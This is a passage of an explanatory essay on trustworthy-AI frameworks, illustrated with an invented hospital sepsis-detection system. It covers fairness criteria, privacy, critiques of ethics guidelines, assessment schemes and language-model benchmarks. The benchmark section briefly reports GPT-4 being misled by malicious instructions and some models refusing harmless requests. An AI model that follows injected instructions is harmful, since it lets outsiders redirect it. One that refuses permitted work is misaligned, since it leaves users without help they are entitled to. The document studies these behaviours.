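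Canada's policy uses fairness in another sense, to mean fair procedure. Software could meet all three criteria in the first table without giving patients reasons or a chance to be heard. Some researchers use "procedural fairness" more narrowly, to mean that a model reaches its results in the same way for different groups. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes research on the COMPAS data in which models often failed this test although they met criteria for fair results.

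Group criteria can also be met in absurd ways. The software could bring the selection rates closer together by flagging younger patients at random. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, therefore propose a criterion for individuals, which is that similar people should receive similar treatment:

**Difference between M(x) and M(y) ≤ d(x, y)**

M(x) stands for patient x's chances of each outcome, and d(x, y) is the distance between two patients, from 0 if they are alike to 1 if they are completely different. If two patients are 0.1 apart, their chances of a warning may differ by at most ten percentage points. The hospital's threshold of 60 could easily break this rule, since a patient who scores 59 never gets a warning and one who scores 61 always does, however alike they are. To comply, the software would have to issue some warnings at random, with a probability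 that rises gradually with the score.

The main difficulty with individual fairness is that people still have to decide how similar two patients are, for example whether a 40-year-old and a 75-year-old with the same blood results count as similar. Dwork and colleagues call justifying this measure of similarity one of the most challenging parts of their approach. They suggest that a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organisation might propose it, and they want it to be public and open to revision.

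### How often developers can avoid the conflict

The impossibility results concern exact equality, but Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, point out that practitioners usually accept small differences. Suppose the hospital allowed gaps of up to ten percentage points. The software could then detect 75% of cases among older patients and 85% among younger ones. Its warnings would be correct 85% of the time for older patients and 75% for younger ones. The false alarm rates would be about 13% and 7%, so every gap would be within the limit. But the software would miss 125 older patients with sepsis instead of 100.

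To keep the gaps within five points without missing more cases, the hospital would need more accurate software. If 93% of warnings were correct and 80% of cases were detected in both groups, the false alarm rate would be 6% for older patients and 1.5% for younger ones. That gap is within the limit, but the rate for older patients would still be four times as high.

Bell and colleagues looked for such near-equality in 16 prediction tasks from five datasets. In data on employment in New York, where between 42% and 50% of each racial group had the outcome, they could nearly satisfy all three criteria (false alarms, missed cases and predictive value) however many people they selected. They could not do so at all for one outcome in Ukrainian exam data, which applied to 4.3% of female and 10.7% of male students. Although these rates differ by only about six points, p/(1 − p) is more than two and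 a half times as high for the male students. Sepsis affects about 5% of patients on the invented hospital's ordinary wards, so the exam data are probably the better guide to what the hospital can achieve. The researchers also used the known outcomes to choose their selections, so their successes show only that a nearly fair selection exists. Building a model that finds one in advance is harder.

A developer who needs to equalise only one rate has a much easier task. In *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020) studied problems in which a public body has to choose whom to help with limited resources, and found that making the models fairer reduced accuracy only negligibly. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also cite research finding that a task almost always has several equally accurate models, some less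 discriminatory than others. A manufacturer that blames unequal results on the need for accuracy should therefore first have to show that it looked for a less discriminatory model that was equally accurate.

More or better data can improve fairness and accuracy together, according to research cited in *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026), a study of property tax assessments. If the sepsis software performs badly for a small ethnic group because its training data included few such patients, adding more of their records could make it more accurate for them without making it less accurate for anyone else.

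*Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) goes further and suggests that the fairness criteria should agree with one another once developers have removed bias from the data. This is plausible where bias created the difference between the groups, as may be partly true of arrests. But if older patients do develop sepsis more often, correcting the records will not change that. Better data can remove a conflict between fairness and accuracy, but the fairness criteria will still conflict as long as the true base rates differ and prediction is imperfect.

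### Privacy

NIST describes privacy as the norms and practices that help protect people's autonomy, identity and dignity. They cover freedom from intrusion, limits on observation and control over information about oneself. For the sepsis software, this could mean collecting only the data the score needs, restricting who can see it, and preventing outsiders from inferring facts about a patient from the software's output.

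Protecting privacy can make unfairness harder to detect. To compare false alarm rates between ethnic groups, the hospital must know each patient's ethnicity. EU data protection law prohibits the use of data on ethnic origin unless an exception applies. This prohibition does not cover age and sex, so the hospital could check for age bias more easily than for ethnic bias. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, allows providers of high-risk systems to use data on ethnic origin to detect and correct bias if this is strictly necessary and other data would not be enough. They must delete the data afterwards.

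The exception does not help if nobody recorded the patients' ethnicity, and patients who have experienced discrimination may have the most reason not to disclose it. Keeping ethnicity out of the software does not prevent bias either, because other data, such as a postcode, can reveal a patient's ethnicity. Dwork and colleagues warn of these "redundant encodings".

Privacy techniques can also make a system less accurate for small groups. The best-known technique, differential privacy, adds random noise so that the results hardly depend on any one person's data. The parameter ε limits this dependence. Adding or removing one person's record can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, which is about 1.11 when ε is 0.1. Differential privacy therefore requires similar results for similar databases. Dwork and colleagues note that their definition of individual fairness generalises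 this requirement to similar people.

Suppose the hospital publishes how many sepsis cases the software missed in each ethnic group. With ε at 0.1, the usual method changes each count by an average of 10 cases, up or down. If the software missed 200 of 1,000 cases in a large group, the published rate would typically be off by one percentage point. If it missed 4 of 20 cases in a small group, the rate would typically be off by 50 points, making it useless.

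Training a model with differential privacy causes a similar problem. Developers limit how much each patient's record can influence the model and then add noise. The model can usually still learn a pattern that appears in thousands of records, but it may miss one that appears in a few dozen. NIST warns that privacy techniques can reduce accuracy when data are sparse, and that this can affect decisions about fairness. A higher ε would reduce the loss of accuracy but protect patients less, and the definition of differential privacy doesn't determine which value is right.

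### Testing a language model for bias

Some tests for bias in language models need no sensitive data about real patients. If the hospital uses a model to read nurses' notes and rate how urgently each patient needs a doctor, a tester could change only the name or stated ethnicity in invented notes and see whether the rating changes. This test applies Dwork and colleagues' criterion to pairs of patients who should count as identical.

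The tester would also need a comparison, because even a trivial change of name or wording can alter a model's answer, as it did in *Humanity's First Exam*. If replacing one English name with another changes 4% of the ratings, and replacing it with a Turkish name changes 5%, the totals alone would be weak evidence of bias. The evidence would be much stronger if the changes for English names raised and lowered urgency equally often, but nearly all those for Turkish names lowered it.

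Such a test would still miss bias in the notes themselves. If nurses write less about patients who speak little English, the model may rate those patients badly even though it ignores names. To detect this, the hospital would have to compare the ratings with what happened to the patients, which requires data about their backgrounds and a choice between the criteria.

### What the frameworks say about trade-offs

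Frameworks generally acknowledge these conflicts. NIST, whose wording on fairness may change in the current revision, writes that there are usually trade-offs between its characteristics of trustworthy AI. It mentions the conflict between privacy and accuracy, and adds that an organisation may have to give up some accuracy to make a system easier to interpret. NIST says that analyses can reveal a trade-off and its extent, but "do not answer questions about how to navigate the tradeoff". That depends on the values at stake, and NIST wants organisations to decide openly and justify their decision. In the example, the hospital can calculate that cutting older patients' false alarm rate to 5% would leave 300 more cases undetected, but it still has to decide whether equal false alarm rates are worth that many missed cases.

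The 2019 European guidelines are somewhat stricter. They call on developers to document each trade-off and the reasons for it, and not to proceed with a system in its current form if no trade-off is ethically acceptable. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document accuracy for specific groups, as McCormack and Bendechache note, but it sets no general limit on how much accuracy may differ between groups.

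NIST also recommends consulting a broad range of interested parties, which would probably be more useful for the sepsis software than for COMPAS. Older patients entering the hospital do not know whether they will develop sepsis. Any of them might have a needless blood test or be saved by an early warning, so many would probably accept the higher false alarm rate. But defendants whom COMPAS wrongly scores as higher risk may lose their freedom, while most of the benefit of detaining people who would reoffend goes to others.

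## The argument that the lists lack operational content

NIST and the European expert group both leave trade-offs between dimensions to the organisations that build or use a system. Critics argue that the frameworks typically leave such decisions open. A developer can learn from one of the lists that AI should be robust, fair and transparent, but not what to measure, what result is good enough or what happens to those who fall short.

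Suppose the manufacturer of the sepsis software publicly commits itself to such a list. A year later, the hospital finds that the software flags only half of the sepsis cases among its cancer patients, and complains that the manufacturer has broken its promise. The manufacturer could answer in four ways, each relying on a gap in the list.

| Gap in the list | The manufacturer's answer |
|---|---|
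| Its terms have incompatible readings. | "Robust" meant that the software works on ordinary adult wards, and it does. |
| No rule settles conflicts between its dimensions. | Better results would have required more cancer patients' records, and the list also calls for privacy. |
| It gives no metric or threshold. | The list contains no minimum detection rate, so half is enough. |
| It binds nobody, and nobody has to answer for breaking it. | The list is voluntary, and the hospital has no right to an explanation. |

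The argument from these gaps is that a list can neither guide a developer nor show that one has failed. Several critics have contributed to this argument, and Munn (2022), in *The uselessness of AI ethics*, comes closest to making all of it. Munn calls AI principles "meaningless", "toothless" and "isolated" in an industry that largely ignores ethics. The criticism has continued since most of the lists appeared. Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues (2026), in *A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools*, still describe a "chasm" between principles and practice.

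### Meanings, conflicts and thresholds

Whittlestone, Nyrup and colleagues (2019) point out in *The Role and Limits of Principles in AI Ethics* that almost everyone can support AI "for the benefit of humanity" because the phrase commits them to hardly anything. Fairness is a more definite aim, but people disagree deeply about what it requires. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, calls such terms "essentially contested concepts". People can interpret them differently, sincerely and for good reasons, and the differences appear only when somebody has to apply the term. Canada's and Japan's policies both call for fairness, for example, but one means fair procedure and the other means no unjustified discrimination. Munn adds that a company can, less innocently, choose whichever reading fits the product it has already decided to sell.

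Lundgren's reply to Munn, *In defense of ethical guidelines* (2023), notes that people who define privacy differently still agree on much of what it covers. A hospital that put its patients' records on a public website would violate privacy on any definition. Vague terms can therefore rule out the worst conduct, but they help much less with the choices developers usually face.

The lists' lack of a rule for resolving conflicts between principles is harder to dispute. Whittlestone and colleagues cite a British House of Lords committee, which called it unacceptable to use any AI system that could substantially affect someone's life unless the system can give a "full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. Some algorithms diagnose illnesses more accurately than doctors but may be unable to give such an explanation. Taken literally, the principle would forbid a hospital to use them even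 if all its patients wanted them used. This principle is more specific than most, but it gives explanation absolute priority and ignores what would be lost.

Mittelstadt adds that no ranking of the principles is universally accepted. *(No) Separation of Concerns* (2026) reports that engineers are generally familiar with ethical principles but have trouble applying them, and that when principles conflict, it is often unclear which should come first.

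The evidence on metrics and thresholds comes from *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (Hagendorff, 2019), which surveyed 21 guidelines and was an earlier version of the survey of 22. Almost all of the guidelines suggested that technical solutions existed for many of the problems they described, but only two included any technical explanation. These were a report on malicious uses of AI and the European guidelines, which included very little. *All that glitters is not gold* (Rees and Müller, 2022) compares demanding robust AI to telling a person to be good, since nobody can judge the result of either without specific measures.

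Many metrics exist, but the lists don't specify which one to use or what value it must reach. *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a white paper from the British research programme RAi UK, concludes that people still have to link principles to measurable factors case by case.

### The comparison with medicine

Medical ethics also relies on very general principles. The best-known list, by the ethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, has four: respect for autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice. "Avoid harm" is no more precise than "AI should be safe", yet Mittelstadt argues that these principles have strongly influenced how doctors and medical institutions behave. He attributes this influence to four things that medicine has and AI development lacks.

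| What medicine has | How it works in medicine | The situation in AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Common aims and fiduciary duties (legal duties to put someone else's interests first) | Doctors share the aim of promoting health, and owe their first duty to the patient. | Companies and their employees owe their first duty to shareholders, whose interests may differ from those of users. |
| A professional history and norms | Doctors have revised their codes over generations, often after terrible abuses. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed Nazi experiments on prisoners. | Developers come from many disciplines, and their codes are short and theoretical. |
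| Proven methods for putting principles into practice | Ethics committees, professional boards and earlier cases turn principles into rules. | Methods exist, but researchers have mostly tried them in universities, not companies. |
| Legal and professional accountability | Patients can sue, and a board can take away a doctor's licence. | Most developers need no licence, so a professional association can expel them but cannot stop them from working. |

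As a result, medical staff seldom have to reason from the principles. A nurse who sees a sepsis warning follows the hospital's protocol, in which others have already worked out much of what "avoiding harm" requires on that ward. A developer who reads the same words has to work out what they require alone, perhaps under a manager who wants to release the product that month.

Mittelstadt accepts that medicine's standards have not prevented all negligence. He also considers the objection that private companies develop many new treatments and have shareholders too. He replies that strict regulation of medical institutions protects patients and research participants from the pursuit of profit. This is a good reply, but it suggests that the four things are not equally important. If regulation can protect patients from profit-seeking companies, AI developers may not need a long history or a shared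 professional culture before principles can affect what they do.

Some of Mittelstadt's own proposals point the same way. He suggests licensing the developers of high-risk systems, and he wants AI ethics to cover businesses as well as individual developers, because employers limit what their staff can do. He was writing before the AI Act, which will regulate high-risk systems but will not require their manufacturers to put patients' interests before their own.

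### Accountability

Accountability means that a particular person or organisation must explain its conduct to somebody with the authority to judge it, and faces a penalty or has to make amends if the judgement is unfavourable. A doctor who misses an obvious case of sepsis may have to explain the mistake to a licensing board, which can end the doctor's career, and to a court, which can award the patient damages. A hospital would not become accountable in this sense just by naming a person in charge of the software. Rees and Müller point out that a call for accountability does not specify to whom a system is accountable, or for what.

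Most frameworks list accountability, but this does not make them binding, because a company that is free to ignore a voluntary list can also ignore that item. The obligation has to come from elsewhere, such as a law, a contract or a professional body. According to Hagendorff, the usual penalties for ignoring ethical guidelines are bad publicity and restrictions on membership of professional bodies, and these are too weak to pose much of a threat. Munn gives the example of an outside council that Google announced in 2019 to check its projects against its AI principles. The council would have had no power to stop a project that violated them.

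Rességuier and Rodrigues (2020), in *AI ethics should not remain toothless!*, object for this reason to using ethics as a substitute for law. They argue that the field has become trapped in an approach based on principles, which companies can easily manipulate, though they do not think ethics is useless.

Of the four gaps, the lack of accountability matters most, because accountability can help fill the others. Negligence law in many countries requires "reasonable care", which is as vague as anything on the frameworks' lists. It works because courts decide what it requires case by case, and people who want to avoid being sued learn from the decisions. An exact threshold would change little if a manufacturer could miss it without consequences.

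Relying on courts has its own drawbacks. RAi UK warns that when regulation is open to interpretation, judges make critical decisions with little technical input. Courts also usually act only after someone has been harmed, so a hospital would do better to agree on a detection rate before the software reaches the ward.

### Ethics washing and the missing red lines

Some critics think the lists are vague on purpose. Metzinger, the philosopher on the European expert group, called its guidelines "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague" in a 2019 newspaper article, excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*. In the same article, he called them the best in the world on the subject.

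In *No red lines*, Klöver and Fanta report his account of how the group softened the text. He and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, had to define "red lines", things that nobody in Europe should do with AI. After several workshops, they proposed a list that included research on autonomous weapons, citizen scoring, automatic facial identification, and AI systems that hide that they are AI. Industry representatives then pressed the group to remove the term. The final version contains neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable", and instead discusses "tensions" between principles that developers should weigh and document.

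Of the group's 52 members, 26 came from companies or their lobbying associations and only four were experts in ethics. Another member, Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC, supported Metzinger's account and said the head of Digitaleurope, a technology trade association, had made sure the term disappeared. The head declined to comment, so the published account comes from members who lost the argument.

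Academics, as well as industry, were responsible for deletions. Metzinger and others had also written a section on long-term risks, such as AI systems that become conscious or too intelligent to control. Two academics in the group, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, threatened to withdraw if these concerns stayed in, and only a hint in a footnote survived. Haggstrom, who worked with Metzinger on some of the drafts, quotes his view of what remained in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019). Metzinger thought the abstract principles "at least acceptable" but believed that the group had destroyed the substance on long-term risks, concrete applications and case studies. Developers would need the applications and case studies most to apply the principles.

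Metzinger uses the term "ethics washing" for companies' practice of joining ethical debates to delay or prevent regulation. Munn uses it similarly but stresses that companies gain the appearance of ethics without the substance. Showing that a company adopted principles to hold off a law is harder than showing that it has not lived up to them, because it requires evidence of the company's motives. A company may also believe in its principles and still find them useful for arguing against regulation.

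*Actionable Principles for Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Stix, 2021) describes how the European Commission used the group's seven requirements as the basis for the legal duties it proposed for high-risk AI. Guidelines therefore did not replace law in Europe, even if companies hoped they would. The AI Act also brought back some of the red lines by banning some social scoring and requiring disclosure for chatbots. It still allows some facial recognition, however, and does not cover military systems.

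The guidelines may still have delayed legislation somewhat. Klöver and Fanta report that the expert group broke off its discussion of legislation in November 2018 because it feared the guidelines would not be ready. The delay lasted months, but the later postponement of the high-risk rules had other causes.

### Whether a code of ethics changes decisions

If the critics are right, showing developers a list of principles should make little difference to what they do. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested this in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* The ACM (Association for Computing Machinery) is one of the largest professional associations in computing. Its code covers computing as a whole rather than AI, but like the AI frameworks, it is general and mostly unenforced.

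The participants were 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States. They imagined that they had just joined a company as its lead developer. About half of them learned only that the company had strong ethical standards. The others learned that its culture was built on the ACM code, saw a short version of the code and could open the full text. Everyone then considered 11 cases, based largely on real dilemmas, and for each chose one of two actions or said they were unsure.

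The code made no statistically significant difference in any of the cases, for students or professionals. The result was the same when the researchers excluded students who had neither opened the full code nor spent at least thirty seconds on the background page.

In some cases, the code could have improved decisions only slightly. In one, participants chose between taking company data home and staying late at the office, and 84% of the professionals in each group chose to stay late. The code could have made a much larger difference in another case, modelled on the software that Volkswagen used to cheat emissions tests. Of the 49 professionals who had seen the code, 21 chose to build software that would evade a test, as did 21 of the 56 who had not seen it.

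The study was too small to rule out a modest effect. With about 50 professionals in each group, the code could have changed the decisions of one person in ten without producing a significant result. The participants were also answering questions about an imaginary company, where nobody would reward or punish them. The experiment is therefore good evidence that reading a code once has little effect, but we can't infer much from it about a company that trains its staff to use a code and dismisses people who break it.

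Research in other fields suggests that this difference matters. McNamara and colleagues cite several earlier experiments in which people made fewer unethical decisions when there was a code of ethics, and others that found no effect. Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis that may explain the mixed results. It found that the mere existence of a code had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour, but codes had an effect when organisations made them part of their culture and actively enforced them.

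Interviews with AI developers also suggest that agreeing with principles is not enough. Munn describes a study by Vakkuri and colleagues of five companies, in which every participant acknowledged that ethics was important but, when asked, said that their development practices did not take it into account.

McNamara and colleagues also found an unexpected pattern in the responses to the Volkswagen case. None of the 19 students who later mentioned the real scandal had chosen to build the software, compared with 12 of the other 44. This does not show that knowing about the scandal changed anyone's mind, because students who follow the news may simply be more careful, and only one professional mentioned it. But it is a reason to test whether developers learn more from cases than from principles. For the makers of sepsis software, an account of how one system missed two thirds of patients with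 sepsis might be more useful than another paragraph on robustness.

### The defence of general principles

Defenders of general principles reply that critics are wrong to expect principles to settle every case in advance. A principle that did so would be either very long or often wrong. Whittlestone and colleagues note that even the strongest supporters of principles in medical ethics regard them as guidelines, which people must make specific for each kind of case and balance when they conflict.

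This reply works only if someone specifies the principles, and two people may specify them differently. *Resolving Ethics Trade-offs in Implementing Responsible AI* (2024) describes six conditions that medical ethicists set for balancing one principle against another, but acknowledges that developers facing the same conflict may still make different trade-offs. Two hospitals might both reason carefully about the sepsis software, yet one might accept more false alarms and the other more missed cases. That would be reasonable if their patients or staff differed, but harder to defend if the hospitals were alike and neither disclosed its choice.

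NIST has a similar reason for leaving thresholds to the organisations that use a system. A detection rate of 80% might be enough on a ward where nurses examine every patient each hour, but dangerous on one where the software is the main safeguard at night. No single figure could suit both wards, let alone every kind of AI system, so there is good reason to keep thresholds out of a general framework. But the hospital still needs a threshold, and NIST's approach depends on the hospital having the expertise to choose a sensible one and a reason to choose a strict one.

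Lundgren goes further and argues that vagueness can be useful. Measures of fairness conflict with one another, and a list that prescribed one would be wrong in some settings. Lundgren therefore prefers lists that name the general value and require developers to choose a measure, apply it and disclose their choice. Lundgren's example is a set of guidelines with more than 70 requirements. One is to balance accuracy against explainability according to the setting, with the advice that accuracy may matter more in healthcare and explainability more in policing.

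Munn doubts that anyone can translate contested values into technical rules. Lundgren answers that guidelines only need conditions that a non-ethicist can check, and do not have to explain how to build a product. One such condition would be "Publish the share of sepsis cases that the software detects in each age group." Anyone can see whether the manufacturer has done this, although the condition does not explain how to detect more cases.

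This is the best reply to the criticism, but Lundgren's own example is less convincing. The example is a requirement that developers describe a system's capabilities and limitations in a "clear, understandable, and proactive manner" that gives people realistic expectations. Lundgren thinks we can clearly determine, by a reasonable standard, whether developers have done this. Two inspectors could easily read the same leaflet about the sepsis software and disagree about whether it met the requirement.

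Lundgren also argues that disclosure lets people avoid products whose makers made choices they dislike, but admits that this works less well when the available products are similar. Disclosure would hardly help a patient who arrives by ambulance and cannot choose the hospital's software. The hospital could use the information on her behalf when it decides what to buy, if it shared her priorities.

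Lists are also useful before anyone builds or buys a system. Whittlestone and colleagues credit them with reducing complicated issues to a few points that people from different fields can understand and agree on, and with providing a basis for standards and regulation. The European guidelines did provide such a basis, but Stix concedes that few policy changes can be traced directly to a set of AI principles. Most of the lists were only a year or two old when Stix wrote, so it was early to judge. The European group also had an advantage over most others that write lists, because the Commission that appointed it could propose laws.

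### A list alone and a list with a procedure

Most of the criticism applies to a list on its own. Such a list cannot settle conflicts or set thresholds, its terms are clear only in extreme cases, and it binds nobody unless a law or contract refers to it. But it can offer a developer some guidance, since a manufacturer that had never thought of comparing older and younger patients might do so after reading the word "fairness". The claim that a list cannot guide a developer at all is therefore too strong. The claim that it cannot show that a developer has failed is closer to the truth. A hospital that kept no record of its sepsis scores would fail any reasonable test of transparency, but most disputes are about less obvious failures.

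An assessment procedure is a set of steps for deciding and recording whether a system meets the list. If the sepsis manufacturer had followed one before selling its software, it would have had to write down which patients the software was for, which metrics it would use, the lowest acceptable result for each, and the reasons for any trade-off. It could not then have answered the hospital's complaint about the cancer patients by inventing a convenient meaning for "robust" or claiming that no detection rate applied. It might also have recorded that privacy was more important than collecting more patients' data. No rule would show whether that decision was right, but the hospital could have read it and objected before buying the software.

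The manufacturer could still answer that the procedure was voluntary. It could also have set its minimum detection rate at 50% and passed its own assessment. Somebody outside the company therefore needs the power to reject a figure that is too low.

The hospital could get some of that power through its contract by requiring the software to detect at least 80% of sepsis cases among cancer patients, asking for test results before paying, and reserving the right to a refund if performance fell. The patients are not parties to the contract, so they depend on the hospital to insist on such terms or on the law to require them.

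## Attempts to turn the lists into tests

Since 2020, expert groups, research institutes and standards bodies have written assessment procedures that the sepsis manufacturer could have followed. Some are questionnaires or schemes for grading evidence. Others are sets of automatic tests, and the European Union has a law with accompanying technical standards. All are more specific than the lists, but most still let the company being assessed decide what results are good enough.

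### Questionnaires and grades

In July 2020 the European expert group published the *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (ALTAI), a questionnaire that organisations fill in about their own systems. It has questions under each of the group's seven requirements. Those under robustness, for example, cover whether low accuracy could cause harm and whether anyone monitors and documents accuracy. The group had revised the list after a trial with more than 350 participants, and it recommends that people from several disciplines answer the questions together.

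The sepsis manufacturer could truthfully answer yes to both questions while its software missed half of all cases. ALTAI specifies the subjects a developer should think about, but it sets no metric or threshold, and nobody outside the company has to see the answers. It is still useful to a manufacturer that forgot to measure accuracy after release, because the question would be a reminder.

The AI Ethics Impact Group, led by the German engineering association VDE and the Bertelsmann foundation, tried to make the answers checkable. Its report *From Principles to Practice* (2020) divides each value into criteria, each criterion into indicators, and each indicator into "observables", which an assessor can look up or measure. For the sepsis software, the value might be reliability, the criterion good performance on the hospital's own patients, and the indicator how recently somebody tested that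 performance. The observables would then be "within the past year", "more than a year ago" and "never".

Each observable gets a grade. The group proposed a label like the EU's energy label for refrigerators, with a separate letter from A to G for transparency, accountability, privacy, justice, reliability and environmental sustainability. A manufacturer that claimed an A for a test it had never run would be making a false statement, whereas a vague "yes" on ALTAI is hard to disprove. But somebody still has to decide that a test within the past year deserves an A, and which grade a given use needs. The group suggested stricter requirements where a system can do more harm and where people have less chance to avoid its decisions, so an E for reliability might be tolerable in an app that picks songs.

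Germany's Fraunhofer Institute for Intelligent Analysis and Information Systems published an assessment catalogue in 2021 whose method resembles how engineers argue that a railway signal is safe. For each of six dimensions, the assessor first judges whether the possible harm is low, medium or high. If it is medium or high, the developer sets criteria (with numbers where possible), documents how the system meets them, and argues that the remaining risk is acceptable. The assessor then considers conflicts between the dimensions.

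This is probably the most useful of the three for a hospital, because it produces a written argument that an outsider can challenge. But the catalogue leaves the numbers to the developer, so two manufacturers could follow it faithfully and set minimum detection rates of 80% and 60%. The hospital could at least see both figures before choosing.

### From "reliable" to a threshold

The hypothetical hospital requires that the software flag at least 80% of sepsis cases and that at least one in three of its warnings be correct. The table shows what the hospital has to decide to turn the principle "the software should be reliable" into a test with these thresholds.

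| Step | The hospital's decision | Value judgement? |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | Reliability is a condition of buying the software. | Yes: reliability is worth a higher price or a delay. |
| Patients | The test covers adults on general wards and cancer patients. | Yes: the hospital accepts less evidence about everyone else. |
| Definition | A case is an infection with organ damage, as two doctors judge from the full record. | Partly: a broader definition would give milder cases a claim to early treatment. |
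| Metric | The test counts cases flagged before treatment began, and the share of warnings that were correct. | Yes: these are the errors that matter most. |
| Measurement | Staff run the software on 1,000 past admissions. | No, once the hospital has chosen the records. |
| Threshold | The software must flag 80% of cases, with one warning in three correct. | Yes: this many missed cases and false alarms are tolerable. |
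| Certainty | The hospital decides how strong the evidence must be. | Yes: either the patients or the manufacturer bear the risk of a wrong result. |
| Consequence | If the software fails, the manufacturer has three months to improve it. | Yes: using it meanwhile is better, or worse, than having nothing. |

Without the words "before treatment began", the metric would count the software's alarm as a success even if a doctor had already started antibiotics and the alarm helped nobody.

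Choosing the threshold is the most obvious value judgement. Suppose the hospital tries three settings of the software on the same 1,000 patients, 50 of whom had sepsis.

| Warning appears at a score of | Cases flagged | False alarms | Share of warnings correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 (90%) | 190 | 19% |
| 60 | 40 (80%) | 95 | 30% |
| 65 | 35 (70%) | 60 | 37% |

None of these settings meets both thresholds, so the hospital has to relax one threshold or reject the software. Moving the setting from 60 to 50 catches 5 more cases but adds 95 false alarms, or 19 for each extra case. This makes sense only if a missed case is at least 19 times as bad as a false alarm. Medical researchers can estimate how many patients die when treatment starts late and how many hours nurses spend on false alarms, but they cannot determine through research how many of those hours a life is worth.

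People tend to overlook how uncertain a test result is. At a setting of 60, the software flagged 80% of cases in the test, but with only 50 cases, the 95% confidence interval for its true detection rate is about 66% to 90%. A hospital that wanted the whole interval to lie above 80% would need the software to flag at least 46 of the 50 cases. That rule protects patients from bad software, but it would also often reject software whose true detection rate is 85%.

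### Averages and weakest items

An assessment usually produces several results, but buyers often want only one. Suppose product A scores 0.9 on four dimensions and 0.2 on the fifth, while product B scores 0.75 on all five.

| Rule for combining scores | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Geometric mean (the fifth root of the product) | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Weakest item | 0.20 | 0.75 |
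| At least 0.7 on every item | Fails | Passes |

Product A wins only when the scores are averaged. If its 0.2 is for reliability, the hospital would be buying software that is private, secure, fair and transparent but misses most cases of sepsis. NIST's remark that trustworthiness is only as strong as its weakest characteristics suggests the weakest-item rule, which gives the better answer in this case.

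The rule can also give a silly answer. If the 0.2 were for energy use, a hospital might reasonably prefer product A, since a saved life matters more than a few kilowatt-hours. The rule also assumes that 0.2 on one scale is as bad as 0.2 on another, which nobody can show when one score is a detection rate and the other is a count of documents. And the more items an assessment has, the more likely one of them is to score badly by chance.

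Any formula involves a judgement about which weaknesses can be offset by strengths elsewhere. An ordinary average treats all five dimensions as equally important, which is a strong assumption even though it looks neutral. For the hospital, the best solution is probably a separate minimum for each dimension, based on the harm a failure would cause. A label with six letters also makes a single G much harder to hide.

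### Benchmarks for language models

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, so its metric is exactly defined and anyone with access to a model can repeat the test.

Two early test suites took their headings partly from the lists. *DecodingTrust* (2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eight subjects, including toxic language, stereotypes, privacy and fairness. GPT-4 usually did better on the standard tests, but malicious instructions misled it more easily, perhaps because it followed instructions more precisely. *TrustLLM* (2024) began with eight principles and compared 16 models. Some models were so cautious that they refused harmless requests, which a test of safety alone would have rewarded. *TrustLLM* tested only six of its eight principles, leaving out transparency and accountability.

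Both suites are now mainly of historical interest, because the models they tested are obsolete and developers have had years to train on the published questions. Newer benchmarks try to make such training less useful. *TrustGen* (2025) generates new test cases instead of reusing a fixed set, and AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, keeps many of its prompts secret. AILuminate covers 12 kinds of hazard, such as advice on violent crime, and unusually, it also sets thresholds. A system is rated "good" if it gives unsafe answers about as often as a reference built from existing models, and "excellent" only if fewer than one answer in a thousand is unsafe. Because the "good" threshold depends on existing models, a system that meets it might still be dangerous if those models are.

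Benchmarks from 2026, such as *Humanity's First Exam* and the agent tests by Rabanser and colleagues, put more emphasis on consistency. That July, the US government also began its own programme, NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*. Researchers can volunteer their models for tests on data that NIST keeps secret, so that the models cannot have seen the answers in training. In its road map, NIST (2026) promises common data, metrics and scoring, which would make results easier to compare between developers than those in most company reports. The initial tasks involve analysing images in quantum science, genomics and public safety, so they would not help a hospital choose sepsis software.

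### Whether benchmarks measure what they name

A benchmark called "fairness" may measure something else. Researchers have begun to check benchmarks for what psychologists call construct validity, which is how well a test measures the quality it is named after.

In *Measuring What Matters* (2025), Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks for language models. Only 16% used statistical tests to compare models, so many published differences between models may be due to chance. The experts also found that benchmarks often claimed to measure abstract qualities, such as reasoning or harmlessness, whose definitions were missing or disputed. Critics of the lists make the same complaint about "fair" and "robust", which suggests that a term can remain vague even when a benchmark scores it.

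*Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (Blodgett and colleagues, 2021) examined the individual questions in four tests of stereotyping. These tests typically compare how a model treats two sentences, one of which expresses a stereotype. Many of the pairs contained mistakes or differed in ways unrelated to a harmful stereotype. *TrustLLM* later reused material from two of the tests, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, so faults in one benchmark can carry over into a larger one.

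A well-written test can also measure the wrong thing. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues compared models' scores on safety benchmarks with their general ability. On several benchmarks, the scores rose largely in step with ability, so a company could release a more capable model and present it as progress in safety. This doesn't prove those benchmarks are invalid, since a more capable model may really make fewer false statements. But a buyer learns little from such a benchmark beyond what the model's general test results already show.

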